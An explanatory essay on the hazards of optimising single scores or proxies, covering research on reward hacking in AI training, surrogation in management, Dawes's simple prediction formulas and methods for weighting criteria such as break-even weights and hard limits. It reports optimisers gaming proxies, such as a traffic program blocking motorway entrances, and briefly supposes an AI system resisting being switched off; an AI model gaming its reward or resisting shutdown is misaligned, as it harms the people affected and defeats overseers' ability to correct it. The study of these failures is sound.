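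This method works only if adding more of any dimension brings steadily smaller gains in true utility, and Neth notes that it also relies on Compactness. His main objection is that the company would need to measure every dimension and how much each one adds to true utility, and a company that could do that would hardly need a proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a company that can change the proxy but can't hold the other dimensions fixed. If the optimiser might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. If the optimiser never wastes resources, maximising a proxy built from the most sensitive dimensions is sure to raise true utility at first, so the company has to update the proxy before things have changed much.

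Less ambitious changes to a proxy can still help. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow the damage by retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback, but each round brings a smaller gain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its theorem's assumptions, maximising a proxy repaired with feedback will do at least as well on the target as an existing way of behaving. Both methods need continuing feedback that reflects the target.

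### Several proxies at once

A decision-maker can also use several proxies and require good results on all of them. Machine-learning researchers do this by combining several reward models, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites evidence that it reduces the harm. But Neth says that all the proxies can omit the same dimension, just as ten tests in reading and mathematics would all fail to measure pupils' curiosity.

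Yang and colleagues tested a related idea, dropping a random selection of criteria from the score at each training step so that no single shortcut would reliably earn a reward. On the scientific questions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge still fell by 16.4 points from its peak when they dropped about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they dropped none. The final score was about 53 per cent with criteria dropped and 46 without. The changes made the score harder to exploit but added no criteria, so they couldn't protect a quality missing from the list.

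### Staying close to what already works

A proxy often seems reasonable because it correlates with the target under normal behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of *reward hacking* on this. It calls a score a correlated proxy if the score correlates positively with the target under some existing way of behaving. Optimising the score counts as reward hacking if it leaves the target worse off than that behaviour did. Like Actual Balance, this definition uses the present as the standard, so a merely disappointing result doesn't count as a failure.

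One simulation uses self-driving cars to improve the flow of traffic. The target is a short total commute for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a program that maximised average speed learned to park cars across the entrances to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

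The researchers then added a penalty for straying from existing behaviour. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four simulations. The pandemic proxy omits the political damage from restrictions, and the glucose proxy gives more weight to saving money on insulin than to patients' health.

| Simulation | Existing behaviour | Proxy maximised | Proxy with penalty | True reward maximised |
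|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Maximising the proxy alone did great damage in all four, and the penalty turned each loss into a gain. In the traffic and glucose simulations, the penalised program achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement possible with the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11 per cent. Staying close to existing behaviour is less useful when the best policy is very different from it.

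Laidlaw and colleagues base the penalty on a theorem. Let r be the correlation between proxy and target under existing behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations under that behaviour. Then

gain on target ≥ (1/r) × [gain on proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² measures how differently often the new behaviour leads to each situation. It grows quickly when situations that used to be rare become common. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the target must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the guarantee disappears, and the target could fall by a quarter of a standard deviation. The theorem doesn't apply at all if the new behaviour leads to situations that never arose before.

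The figures in the table slightly overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who couldn't observe the true reward would have to guess the strength. The paper's formula suggests a value, but calculating it requires an estimate of r.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's "chill optimization" is less demanding. The decision-maker constructs the best proxy available and starts maximising it, stops if true utility begins to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. She has to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. The person who started at (2, 2) would stop at (4, 2), with a true utility of 6. She isn't guaranteed to reach the best state, and if true utility falls from the first step, she gains nothing.

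Experiments give some support to stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a chatbot for moving away from its original answers had much the same effect as ending its training sooner. Khalaf and colleagues devised a way to find the best stopping point, but it needs a sample of answers whose true quality is known. Their result that quality changes direction at most once makes the search much easier, because quality won't recover once it has risen and then started to fall.

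Aouad and colleagues connect the stopping point to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a developer learns about it from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The expected gain on the target can't exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where K limits how far the chatbot may move from its original answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), moving further can't raise this limit and may do harm. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. If the best possible gain were proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

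Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a large reward model as the target. The peak gains fitted a curve based on √(ln M) very closely, although for the smallest proxy model a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well. The rule gives a developer a reason to stop before seeing any decline, but it works only if the comparisons reflect the whole target. More comparisons wouldn't help if the people making them never considered the omitted dimension.

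Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell that things are getting worse. Neth mentions that the effects of a proxy may be delayed, and that laws or institutions may keep a policy going after people have noticed the harm. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Even a clear decline may have another cause. If attendance drops during a flu epidemic, a school district that blames the drop on its bonus for high marks could abandon a scheme that was helping.

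## Whether single scores are more objective than judgment

A district that ranks its schools by committee instead of by marks still has to judge what matters, and the committee may be less consistent than a formula. Critics of single scores therefore can't just point out that the scores contain value judgments. Their main objection is that people mistake those judgments for facts.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict rules of calculation largely in response to outsiders' distrust of officials. An official who closes the school she thinks is worst has to defend her opinion, but if she follows a rule of closing the school with the lowest average mark, she can say she had no choice. Anyone who averages the same marks gets the same answer, which protects schools from her personal dislikes. But the rule still came from somebody's view of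 what schools are for.

### Objectivity laundering

In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a score looks free of human values when a lot of calculation follows somebody's decision about what counts as success. He compares this to passing dirty money through enough clean transactions to hide where it came from.

Sometimes the result of a calculation depends on a value judgment that is hard to see in the arithmetic. Nguyen borrows an example from Porter, a 1948 cost-benefit analysis that valued each day a tourist spent in an American national park at 12.5 cents. An accountant can estimate the profits of local hotels fairly objectively, but has no similar way to value a day in the mountains. Suppose a road costs $200,000 and its only benefit is a million extra visitor days. At 12.5 cents a day, the benefit is $125,000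 and the road isn't worth building. At anything over 20 cents, it is worth building, and checking the engineers' estimates won't settle which value is right.

Nguyen's other example is the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. An investor who can put $1,000 into a chocolate factory and get $1,100 back next year should do so if her rate is below 10 per cent. Nguyen calls the rate a value decision. His point is stronger when the people who pay and the people who benefit belong to different generations than it is for this investor, who can base her rate on a fact, the interest she could earn elsewhere. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at a rate of 1 per cent and about $7,600 at 5 per cent.

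People can also hide a value judgment by replacing a complicated quality with a simple one. One of Nguyen's students suggested weight loss as an objective measure of getting healthy. A scale measures weight objectively, but using weight to represent health is a value judgment. Nguyen cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who thinks that what counts as health depends partly on what a person wants from her body. An Olympic sprinter may accept painful knees in old age for a chance at a medal, while a casual climber wants knees that will still survive a fall in his sixties. Even a measure that combined long life with few injuries would rate running on a treadmill above running on a rough mountain trail, because it would not count the skill involved in trail running.

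Wine critics face a similar problem when they score wines out of 100. A wine that is superb with roast chicken may be dull with steak, so they taste without food to keep the meal from affecting the score. High scores sell wine, so many winemakers now produce "fruit bombs", whose big flavours do well in tastings but are less interesting with food. Nguyen worries that someone who grows up drinking these may never find out how interesting wine can be with a meal. This is close to what he calls *value capture*, in which people let a simplified, usually numerical, version of their values replace the richer original. In a typical case, a woman takes up walking for her health and ends up caring mainly about her step count.

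Nguyen thinks large-scale measurement works best for qualities that stay the same across contexts, that people can count mechanically and that involve no value judgment, such as whether an antibiotic has killed the bacteria. The last condition would rule out most scores for schools and countries, though he accepts that rough measures help in dealing with large populations. Laundering also requires concealment, so an agency would not be laundering its judgment if it announced that it was valuing a visitor's day at 12.5 cents and showed what would change at 25 cents.

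### Managers who treat the measure as the goal

Accounting researchers have studied a mistake much like value capture, which Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) call *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation*. Surrogation occurs when managers forget that a measure only represents a strategy and act as though it were the strategy. For instance, a manager who is supposed to please customers starts trying to raise survey scores instead. In two experiments, the researchers found that surrogation was more common when managers' pay depended on one measure of a strategy than on several.

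In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online participants to imagine running a city's water treatment plant and to cut costs by choosing one of nine treatments. All nine met the quality standard, but the consultant who proposed them warned that they might still make the water worse. Half the participants received a fixed $5 on top of a basic fee, and the other half received a bonus of 20 per cent of the plant's savings, converted into real money. On a scale where higher numbers meant more surrogation, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a difference of about one standard deviation. Whether participants were told that the city council was rigid or flexible about savings made no significant difference.

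The bonus paid people for the choice that Akinyele counted as surrogation, so a participant could have remembered that clean water was the goal and still have wanted the money. Studies without such payments are better evidence that people confuse the measure with the goal. *Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and mental effort, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay didn't depend on it. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found less surrogation in people who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity. That fits the idea that surrogation is a mental shortcut, although those people may have been more interested in the task.

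Surrogation is also hard to identify in a real company. Wells Fargo, an American bank, wanted long relationships with its customers and used the number of products it sold them as a measure. According to the NZ Herald, employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The article attributes this to surrogation, but the bank also set demanding sales quotas and offered rewards for meeting them. Employees may have opened the accounts to meet their quotas while still knowing what the bank was trying to achieve.

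The experiments suggest that people can resist surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found that managers who helped choose a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes research by Jeremiah Bentley in which people diverted less effort to the measure when they were asked to explain their decisions in words. Surrogation is therefore a reason for an organisation to use scores carefully, but it doesn't show that the organisation would decide better without them.

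### Why simple formulas often predict better than experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas generally did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found no study in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same information. He also showed that even a very crude formula could outperform experts.

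At the University of Oregon, Dawes took psychology graduate applicants' test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. He standardised the three figures and added them with equal weights. The total correlated at 0.48 with the ratings professors later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgment. The committee's figure is shaky because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students, but other studies found similar gaps. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in five of them.

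| What people predicted | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
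| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Researchers copied a judge by working out which weights best matched her past predictions and then applying those weights to every case. The copy did better than the judge in all five studies, probably because a real judge is swayed by irrelevant details and treats similar cases differently. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also drew weights at random, requiring only that each measure count in the right direction, and on average these did about as well as the copies. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from applying the same rule every time, not from the judge's particular weights.

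Fitted weights are those that would have predicted best in an earlier sample. In a small sample they partly reflect luck, and Dawes estimated that they need 15 or 20 cases per measure to do better than equal weights. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 measures, or about 78 patients per measure, and fitted weights predicted clearly better. Equal weights predicted better in the studies of grades, which had 90 students and 10 measures. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) notes that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew the same lesson from Dawes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

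Even a formula with two terms can work. Dawes reports that subtracting a couple's rate of arguments from their rate of lovemaking correctly classified 40 of 42 couples as happy or unhappy. In a later study of 27 people, the difference had a correlation of 0.40 with self-rated happiness. Another study found a correlation of 0.81, but its participants gave their ratings after counting, and one decided to get a divorce when she saw her figures. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, therefore advises asking people about their relationship before they count. The participants may have learned something true about their marriages from the numbers, or they may have begun to judge their marriages by them.

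Later reviews supported Meehl, though less one-sidedly than Dawes's account suggests. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest they did about equally well, so the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper.

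Experts contribute a good deal to these formulas. In one study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but combine the information badly. An expert may also know something the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg.

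### Bias, fairness and checking

People rarely see their own errors clearly. Dawes mentions a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it less attentively and receives the small tip he predicted. Admissions officers can likewise credit their own judgment when an applicant they favoured does well, though the course itself may explain much of that success.

An outsider can examine a formula more easily than a committee's intuitions. Ravallion could show that the Human Development Index valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents because UNDP publishes its method. A committee might make an equally strange trade-off for years without anyone, including its members, noticing. Testing a formula also shows how often it is wrong. A dean told Dawes that a formula's correlation with later success was only 0.4 and the committee's was 0.2, and that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that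 explaining 16 per cent of the variance was better than explaining 4 per cent, and that much of the remainder might be impossible to predict. A formula reported with its correlation gives people less false confidence than an interviewer who has never counted her mistakes.

Dawes also thought formulas were fairer. He once overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her based on numbers alone, without an interview. But her grades reflected years of work, and he knew of no evidence that a half-hour conversation would predict her success better. Admitting someone with a low score because of a special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

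This is a strong case for scores over unaided judgment for prediction. It also answers part of Porter's complaint, since a rule that keeps out officials' own opinions also keeps out their prejudices. But a formula consistently applies any prejudice in its data or in the choice of outcome to predict.

### When the weights matter

Equal weights work well partly because many different weights produce almost the same ranking. Suppose two standardised dimensions have a correlation of ρ. One score weights them 50/50 and another weights them 80/20. The correlation between the two scores is

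√[(0.5 + 0.5ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)].

The next table also shows how often the scores put a pair of options in opposite orders, assuming that both dimensions follow bell curves.

| Correlation between dimensions | Correlation between scores | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.99 | 4% |
| +0.5 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 17% |
| −0.5 | 0.69 | 26% |
| −0.9 | 0.36 | 38% |

If students with high test scores usually have good grades as well, a college will admit much the same people whatever weights it gives the two measures. If high scores tend to go with low grades, the weights decide a large share of the comparisons between applicants. Dawes himself notes that the result seems to hold as long as the measures are not negatively correlated.

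Measures often conflict among the options people take seriously. Once an investor comparing funds on two measures has removed every dominated fund, the rest rank in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. In the earlier example, removing fund D leaves three funds that rank A, B, C by expected return and C, B, A by safety. Colleges create a similar pattern when they accept weak test scores only from applicants with excellent grades. The evidence that weights hardly matter comes mostly from measures that rise together, so it gives little reassurance to someone choosing between return and safety, or between income and a longer life.

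### Prediction and valuation

When Dawes compared two ways of predicting grades, he could check both against the students' actual grades. A formula can make a district's value judgments consistent, but no later outcome will show whether the district was right to treat a point of attendance as worth one mark.

Dawes nonetheless described a use of the method in a dispute about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would be more likely to stop someone from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides called in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The policymakers named three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk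 to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way was more effective than the standard one and less likely to injure people, and everyone involved accepted it.

Separating the facts about bullets from the aims of the policy was an achievement. It also showed that the new bullet dominated the old one, so rejecting the old one required no weights. But eight bullets were undominated, and the choice among them depended on the weights. The experts' ratings for serious injury and risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving all three dimensions the same weight counted avoiding harm roughly twice as much as stopping effectiveness. That may well be the right balance for a police force, but equal weights were no more neutral than any others, and ballistics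 tests could not have shown whether they were right.

Prediction involves values too, because somebody has to choose the outcome to predict. A formula that predicted professors' ratings perfectly would not show that professors rate the right qualities. Dawes admits that grades and diagnoses are short-term and rather shallow outcomes. He answers that nobody has given a reason to think experts would predict deeper ones any better. That is a good defence of formulas as predictors, but not of the choice of outcome.

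Prediction also requires judging how bad different errors are. Two critics of Dawes, William Remus and Lawrence Jenicke, objected that correlations don't account for this. Dawes had a convincing reply for admissions, since a university with a fixed number of places needs only a ranking, but he dismissed the objection too quickly for psychiatric diagnosis. If missing a psychosis is as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act when the probability of psychosis is above one half. If missing it is four times as bad, she should act when the probability is above one fifth. Two doctors who weigh these errors differently could therefore use the same formula and still treat many patients differently.

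### Whether leaving something out is a judgment

The statistician who calculates a school's average mark might say that she has made no judgment about attendance. Her job is to measure marks, somebody else measures attendance, and the district decides what to do about both. On this view, the average isn't flawed for omitting attendance, because it is only meant to measure marks.

Philosophers of science have given reasons to doubt that measurement is free of value judgments. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that scientists need values to decide how much evidence is enough, because being wrong has consequences. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous raises the risk of needless regulation, while calling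 it harmless raises the risk that people will be exposed to danger. Douglas thinks values can help decide how much evidence to demand, but that wanting a chemical to be safe doesn't count as evidence that it is.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), Anna Alexandrova discusses *mixed claims*, which state a cause or a correlation but include a term, such as "well-being", whose definition requires a value judgment. "Smaller classes improve education" is a mixed claim because testing it requires deciding what a good education includes, whereas "smaller classes raise marks" is an ordinary factual claim. Alexandrova thinks research on mixed claims can still be objective if scientists state these decisions openly and let other people challenge them.

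These arguments don't make every omission a value judgment. The statistician may leave out building safety because of a factual belief that every school has passed the same inspection. Alexandrova's point applies when a column of average marks in reading and mathematics is labelled "best schools", but not when it is labelled "average mark in reading and mathematics". Douglas holds that scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, so a publisher who knows that parents will read the table as a guide to education can't put all the blame on them for misreading it.

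How the figure is used matters even more than its heading. Leaving out attendance is a real division of labour if someone else considers attendance before the district acts and has the power to change the decision. Morningstar, for example, leaves investors to decide how much to put in emerging markets, and they can do that before they buy anything. But if a district automatically expands the school with the highest average mark, no one considers attendance, and it has zero weight in the decision.

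Surrogation makes the division of labour less reliable. An official who is allowed to consider attendance may still forget to, because the marks are in front of her and attendance is in another department's report. A district can test for this by asking whether any plausible fall in attendance would have changed its last few decisions. If school A would have won the money with a third of its pupils missing, nobody was considering attendance, even if it was someone's job.

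## Methods for finding and stating the hidden judgments

Suppose a health service has to choose one of four migraine drugs. It scores each drug from 0 to 1 on benefit, affordability and safety, with higher scores being better, and publishes the average of the benefit and affordability scores.

| Drug | Benefit | Affordability | Safety | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
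| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

P ranks first, although it is by far the least safe. Somebody may have left safety out because they decided it didn't matter, or because the data arrived late. Either way, anyone with the full table can work out how much leaving it out changes the ranking, and much of that work doesn't require people to agree on the right weights.

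### Listing what the score leaves out

The first step is to list everything that matters about a migraine drug and ask how the published score would change if each item got worse. The score wouldn't change if the drug became less safe, slower to work or harder to take. The service can ignore the last two if all four drugs are daily tablets that work equally fast, but it can't ignore safety, because the drugs differ widely on it and the leading drug has the lowest safety figure.

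A list like this depends on who writes it. In *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, Thomas (2019) recommends involving the people a metric will affect, and points out that most teachers could have predicted what would happen if officials judged them mainly by test scores. Migraine patients might mention a side effect that the service's accountants don't know about.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests an exercise he calls pre-gaming, in which designers imagine how someone could exploit a metric before the designers adopt it. For example, the maker of P might raise its benefit score by testing it only on people with mild migraines. If the service foresaw this, it would know to record how ill the patients in each trial were. Manheim also recommends structured discussion when people's goals are vague or conflict, though he admits that it takes too many resources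 for many small decisions. If the goals can't be reconciled, he thinks a metric that doesn't account for the conflict is often worse than none.

### Removing dominated options

Q beats T on all three dimensions, so Q dominates T. Q ranks above T in every weighted average without negative weights, so the service can drop T without settling how much safety matters.

The conclusion that Q dominates T is only as reliable as the list of dimensions. If T were the only one of the four options that was safe in pregnancy, Q would no longer dominate it. A dominated option can still be second best, so the service should also keep a record of T in case Q becomes unavailable. T couldn't be second best here, though, because no set of weights puts it above both P and R.

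### Break-even weights

Let w be the weight on safety, with the rest split equally between benefit and affordability. Then

score = (1 − w) × published score + w × safety.

| Weight on safety | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The *break-even weight* is the value of w at which two drugs swap places. If one drug leads on the published score but trails on safety, setting their scores equal gives

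break-even weight = lead on published score / (lead on published score + deficit on safety).

P leads Q by 0.10 on the published score and trails it by 0.40 on safety, so they swap places at w = 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. Q leads R by 0.15 on the published score and trails it by 0.20 on safety, so they swap at w = 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. P comes first when w is below 0.20, Q when w is between 0.20 and about 0.43, and R when w is above that.

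These limits are easier to judge as exchange rates. When safety has a weight of 0.20, benefit has 0.40, so anyone who prefers P on this formula must think a point of safety is worth less than half a point of benefit, and anyone who prefers R must think it is worth more than one and a half points. If one official would set the safety weight at 0.25 and another at 0.40, they don't need to agree on the weight, because both should choose Q.

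The result depends on the equal split between benefit and affordability. If all the remaining weight went to benefit, P would stay ahead of Q until safety had a weight of 0.43. If it all went to affordability, Q would lead even with no weight on safety.

### Testing every set of weights

The service can avoid choosing a split by considering every set of three weights that add up to 1, with none below zero. If all these sets count equally, P comes first in 32 per cent of them, Q in 35 per cent and R in 33 per cent.

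Q is by far the most robust choice, although the three percentages are close. It never falls below second place, whereas P comes last if only safety counts and R comes last if only benefit counts. Q also never trails the winner by more than 0.3, while R can trail by 0.5 and P by 0.6. A committee that can't agree on weights could reasonably choose Q for these reasons. The percentages alone would be a poor reason to choose it, because they count weights that nobody holds, such as 98 per cent on affordability, as heavily as sensible ones.

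An official who knows only whether safety or benefit deserves more weight can still rule out one of the three drugs. If safety deserves at least as much weight as benefit, P can't come first. If benefit deserves at least as much weight as safety, R can at best tie with Q.

### Weights that favour one option

Supporters of a low-ranked option often blame the weights. One way to test this complaint is to find the weights that give the option its highest possible rank. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) does this for 36 countries in the OECD's Better Life Index, which covers eleven dimensions, including income, health, safety and life satisfaction. Visitors to the index's website choose their own weight for each dimension, from 0 to 5.

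For a given country c, the search chooses weights to maximise

the number of other countries k for which Σ w_q x_qc ≥ Σ w_q x_qk,

where w_q is the weight on dimension q and x_qc is country c's value on it. In other words, it looks for the weights under which c does at least as well as as many other countries as possible. If several sets of weights give the same rank, it picks one that puts the country furthest ahead of the next one down.

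In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could rank first with some choice of weights. Poland ranked 26th with equal weights, but came first with a weight of 4 on safety, 2 on education and zero on the other nine dimensions. Spain rose from 21st to first when only health and work-life balance counted. Germany came first only with a mix of weights on six dimensions, and its lead was only about 0.01 on a ten-point scale.

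The search also shows whether a country's low rank can be blamed on the weights. Mexico could rise from 35th to seventh if only life satisfaction counted, because it did fairly well on that and badly on most other dimensions. Chile could get no higher than 21st under any weighting of the eleven dimensions, because it was relatively weak on all of them, so its low rank can't be blamed only on how the index weights them.

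A first place found this way is weak evidence that a country is the best place to live. Most countries reached their highest rank with several weights at zero, and on average only about three dimensions counted. Lorenz and colleagues note that this conflicts with the idea that a good life has many dimensions, and suggest setting a minimum weight for each. Such a minimum can greatly change which options can win. Among the four drugs, for example, any of P, Q and R can come first if the minimum is 0.25, but only Q can if it is 0.30.

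*Benefit of the doubt* weighting goes further and gives every option its own most favourable weights at the same time. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) explains that an option's score is the highest weighted sum it can get, provided no option would score above 1 with the same weights. P scores 1 by putting all its weight on benefit, Q by putting it on affordability and R by putting it on safety. T can get only 0.85, which confirms that it is a poor choice, but the other three remain tied.

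Wong and colleagues found the same drawback when they rated how efficiently 39 organisations used paid AI services. Seven got a perfect score, several by placing nearly all their weight on one measure. Lorenz and colleagues also object that countries scored with different weights aren't being compared by the same standard. Their own method searches for weights that favour one country at a time, then applies those weights to all the others.

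### Swing weighting

An official who has to choose a weight for safety may not know what number to give. In *swing weighting*, a method from decision analysis, she judges how much it would be worth to move each dimension from its worst available level to its best. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out much of the underlying theory in the 1970s.

She first needs to know what the scores mean. Suppose that benefit is the share of patients whose migraines stop, that affordability falls by 0.1 for every $100 the drug costs per patient each year, and that safety falls by 0.1 for each patient in 100 who has a serious side effect. The drugs then range from 40 to 90 patients helped in 100, from $500 to $300 a year, and from seven to one serious side effects. She then follows these steps:

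1. She imagines a drug with the worst figure on every dimension. It helps 40 patients, costs $500 and causes seven serious side effects.
2. She picks the improvement she wants most. If she would rather cut side effects from seven to one than make either of the other improvements, that change gets 100 points.
3. She rates the other improvements against it. Suppose she gives 75 points to helping 90 patients instead of 40, and 25 points to cutting the cost from $500 to $300.
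4. She gives each drug points in proportion to how far it goes from the worst figure to the best, and adds them up.

Q gets two-fifths of the benefit points, all the affordability points and two-thirds of the safety points, for a total of about 122. R gets 113, P gets 88 and T gets 65.

Her answers also imply exchange rates that she can check. She gives nearly 17 points for preventing one serious side effect and 1.5 for helping one more patient, so she would give up helping 11 patients to prevent one serious side effect. She gives 25 points for saving $200 a year on each of 100 patients, which is $20,000 a year, or $800 per point. She therefore values helping one patient at $1,200 a year and preventing one serious side effect at about $13,300. If either figure seems far too low to her, she can revise her points before anyone buys a drug. The service can also publish the figures so that patients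 can argue about them.

### Judging importance without ranges

A common mistake is to ask how important safety or cost is in general, without saying how much the options differ. Suppose officials say benefit deserves 60 per cent of the weight, affordability 30 per cent and safety 10 per cent. A consultant then rescales each dimension so that the worst drug gets 0 and the best gets 1. Drug P wins with a weighted score of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for drug Q.

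Now the consultant removes T, because Q dominates it. T was the most expensive drug, so the range of costs shrinks from $200 to $100. P, which was halfway up the affordability scale, is now at the bottom, and its score falls to 0.60. Q still scores 0.61 and now wins. Removing a drug that nobody should choose has changed the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

Swing weighting avoids this because the official would notice that she was now judging a $100 saving instead of a $200 one. If she gave it half as many points, P would stay ahead by the same margin as before.

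Adding up points still assumes that each step along a dimension is equally valuable, although cutting side effects from seven to four may matter more than cutting them from four to one. It also assumes that the exchange rate between two dimensions doesn't depend on the third. But making a drug cheaper is worth almost nothing if the drug is so dangerous that hardly anyone would take it.

### Hard limits

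Some people would reject P however many migraines it stopped. They can express this as a *hard limit*, a minimum that every option must meet, like the district's 90 per cent for attendance. A minimum of 0.5 on safety would rule out P, and Q would then have the highest published score.

The argument for a limit is that no weighted average can replace it. Lonkar (2026) proves this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a paper on software that reads bank statements and invoices. Such software may read nearly every character correctly and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, so a high average can hide a disastrous error.

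The proof works for any average of two or more dimensions whose weights are positive and add up to 1. Let w be the weight on the critical dimension, and compare two options:

- Option A scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − w.
- Option B scores b on every dimension, so its average is b.

If a weighted average gives the critical dimension a weight of w, an option A that scores 0 on that dimension and 1 on the others ranks above an option B that scores b on every dimension whenever b is below 1 − w. With a weight of 0.2 on safety, for example, a drug that scores 0 on safety and 1 on the other two dimensions averages 0.8 and beats one that scores 0.75 on all three. Increasing the weight makes such cases rarer but can't rule them out as long as w is less than 1.

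The geometric mean, which the Human Development Index uses, gives A a score of zero, but it only partly solves the problem. With three equally weighted dimensions, an option that scores 1, 1 and 0.2 has a geometric mean of 0.58 and still ranks above one that scores 0.5 on all three.

Lonkar accepts that averages are useful for ranking options that have passed the limits, but he objects to using them to decide whether an option is safe enough to consider.

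### Whether a limit avoids the value judgment

The choice of limit can determine the winner, just as the choice of weights can. Any limit above 0.3 and up to 0.7 makes Q the winner on the published score. A limit above 0.7 and up to 0.9 leaves only R, and a higher limit leaves no drug. An official who had seen the table and wanted P could set the limit at 0.3 and announce that every drug had passed. Lonkar says that limits and weights are decisions about risk, and that people should set them before they see the test results.

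A limit also implies an extreme exchange rate, because no amount of benefit can make up for falling below it. With a limit of 0.7, the service would accept Q and reject a free drug that cured everyone but had a safety score of 0.69. The difference is one serious side effect per 1,000 patients. A weight would handle this case better, but a limit makes more sense when falling below it makes the other dimensions almost worthless, or when people have an incentive to sacrifice safety for a higher score.

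Checking whether an option meets a limit can also be harder than it sounds. Suppose none of the n patients in a trial has a serious side effect. Lonkar gives the highest rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, as

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

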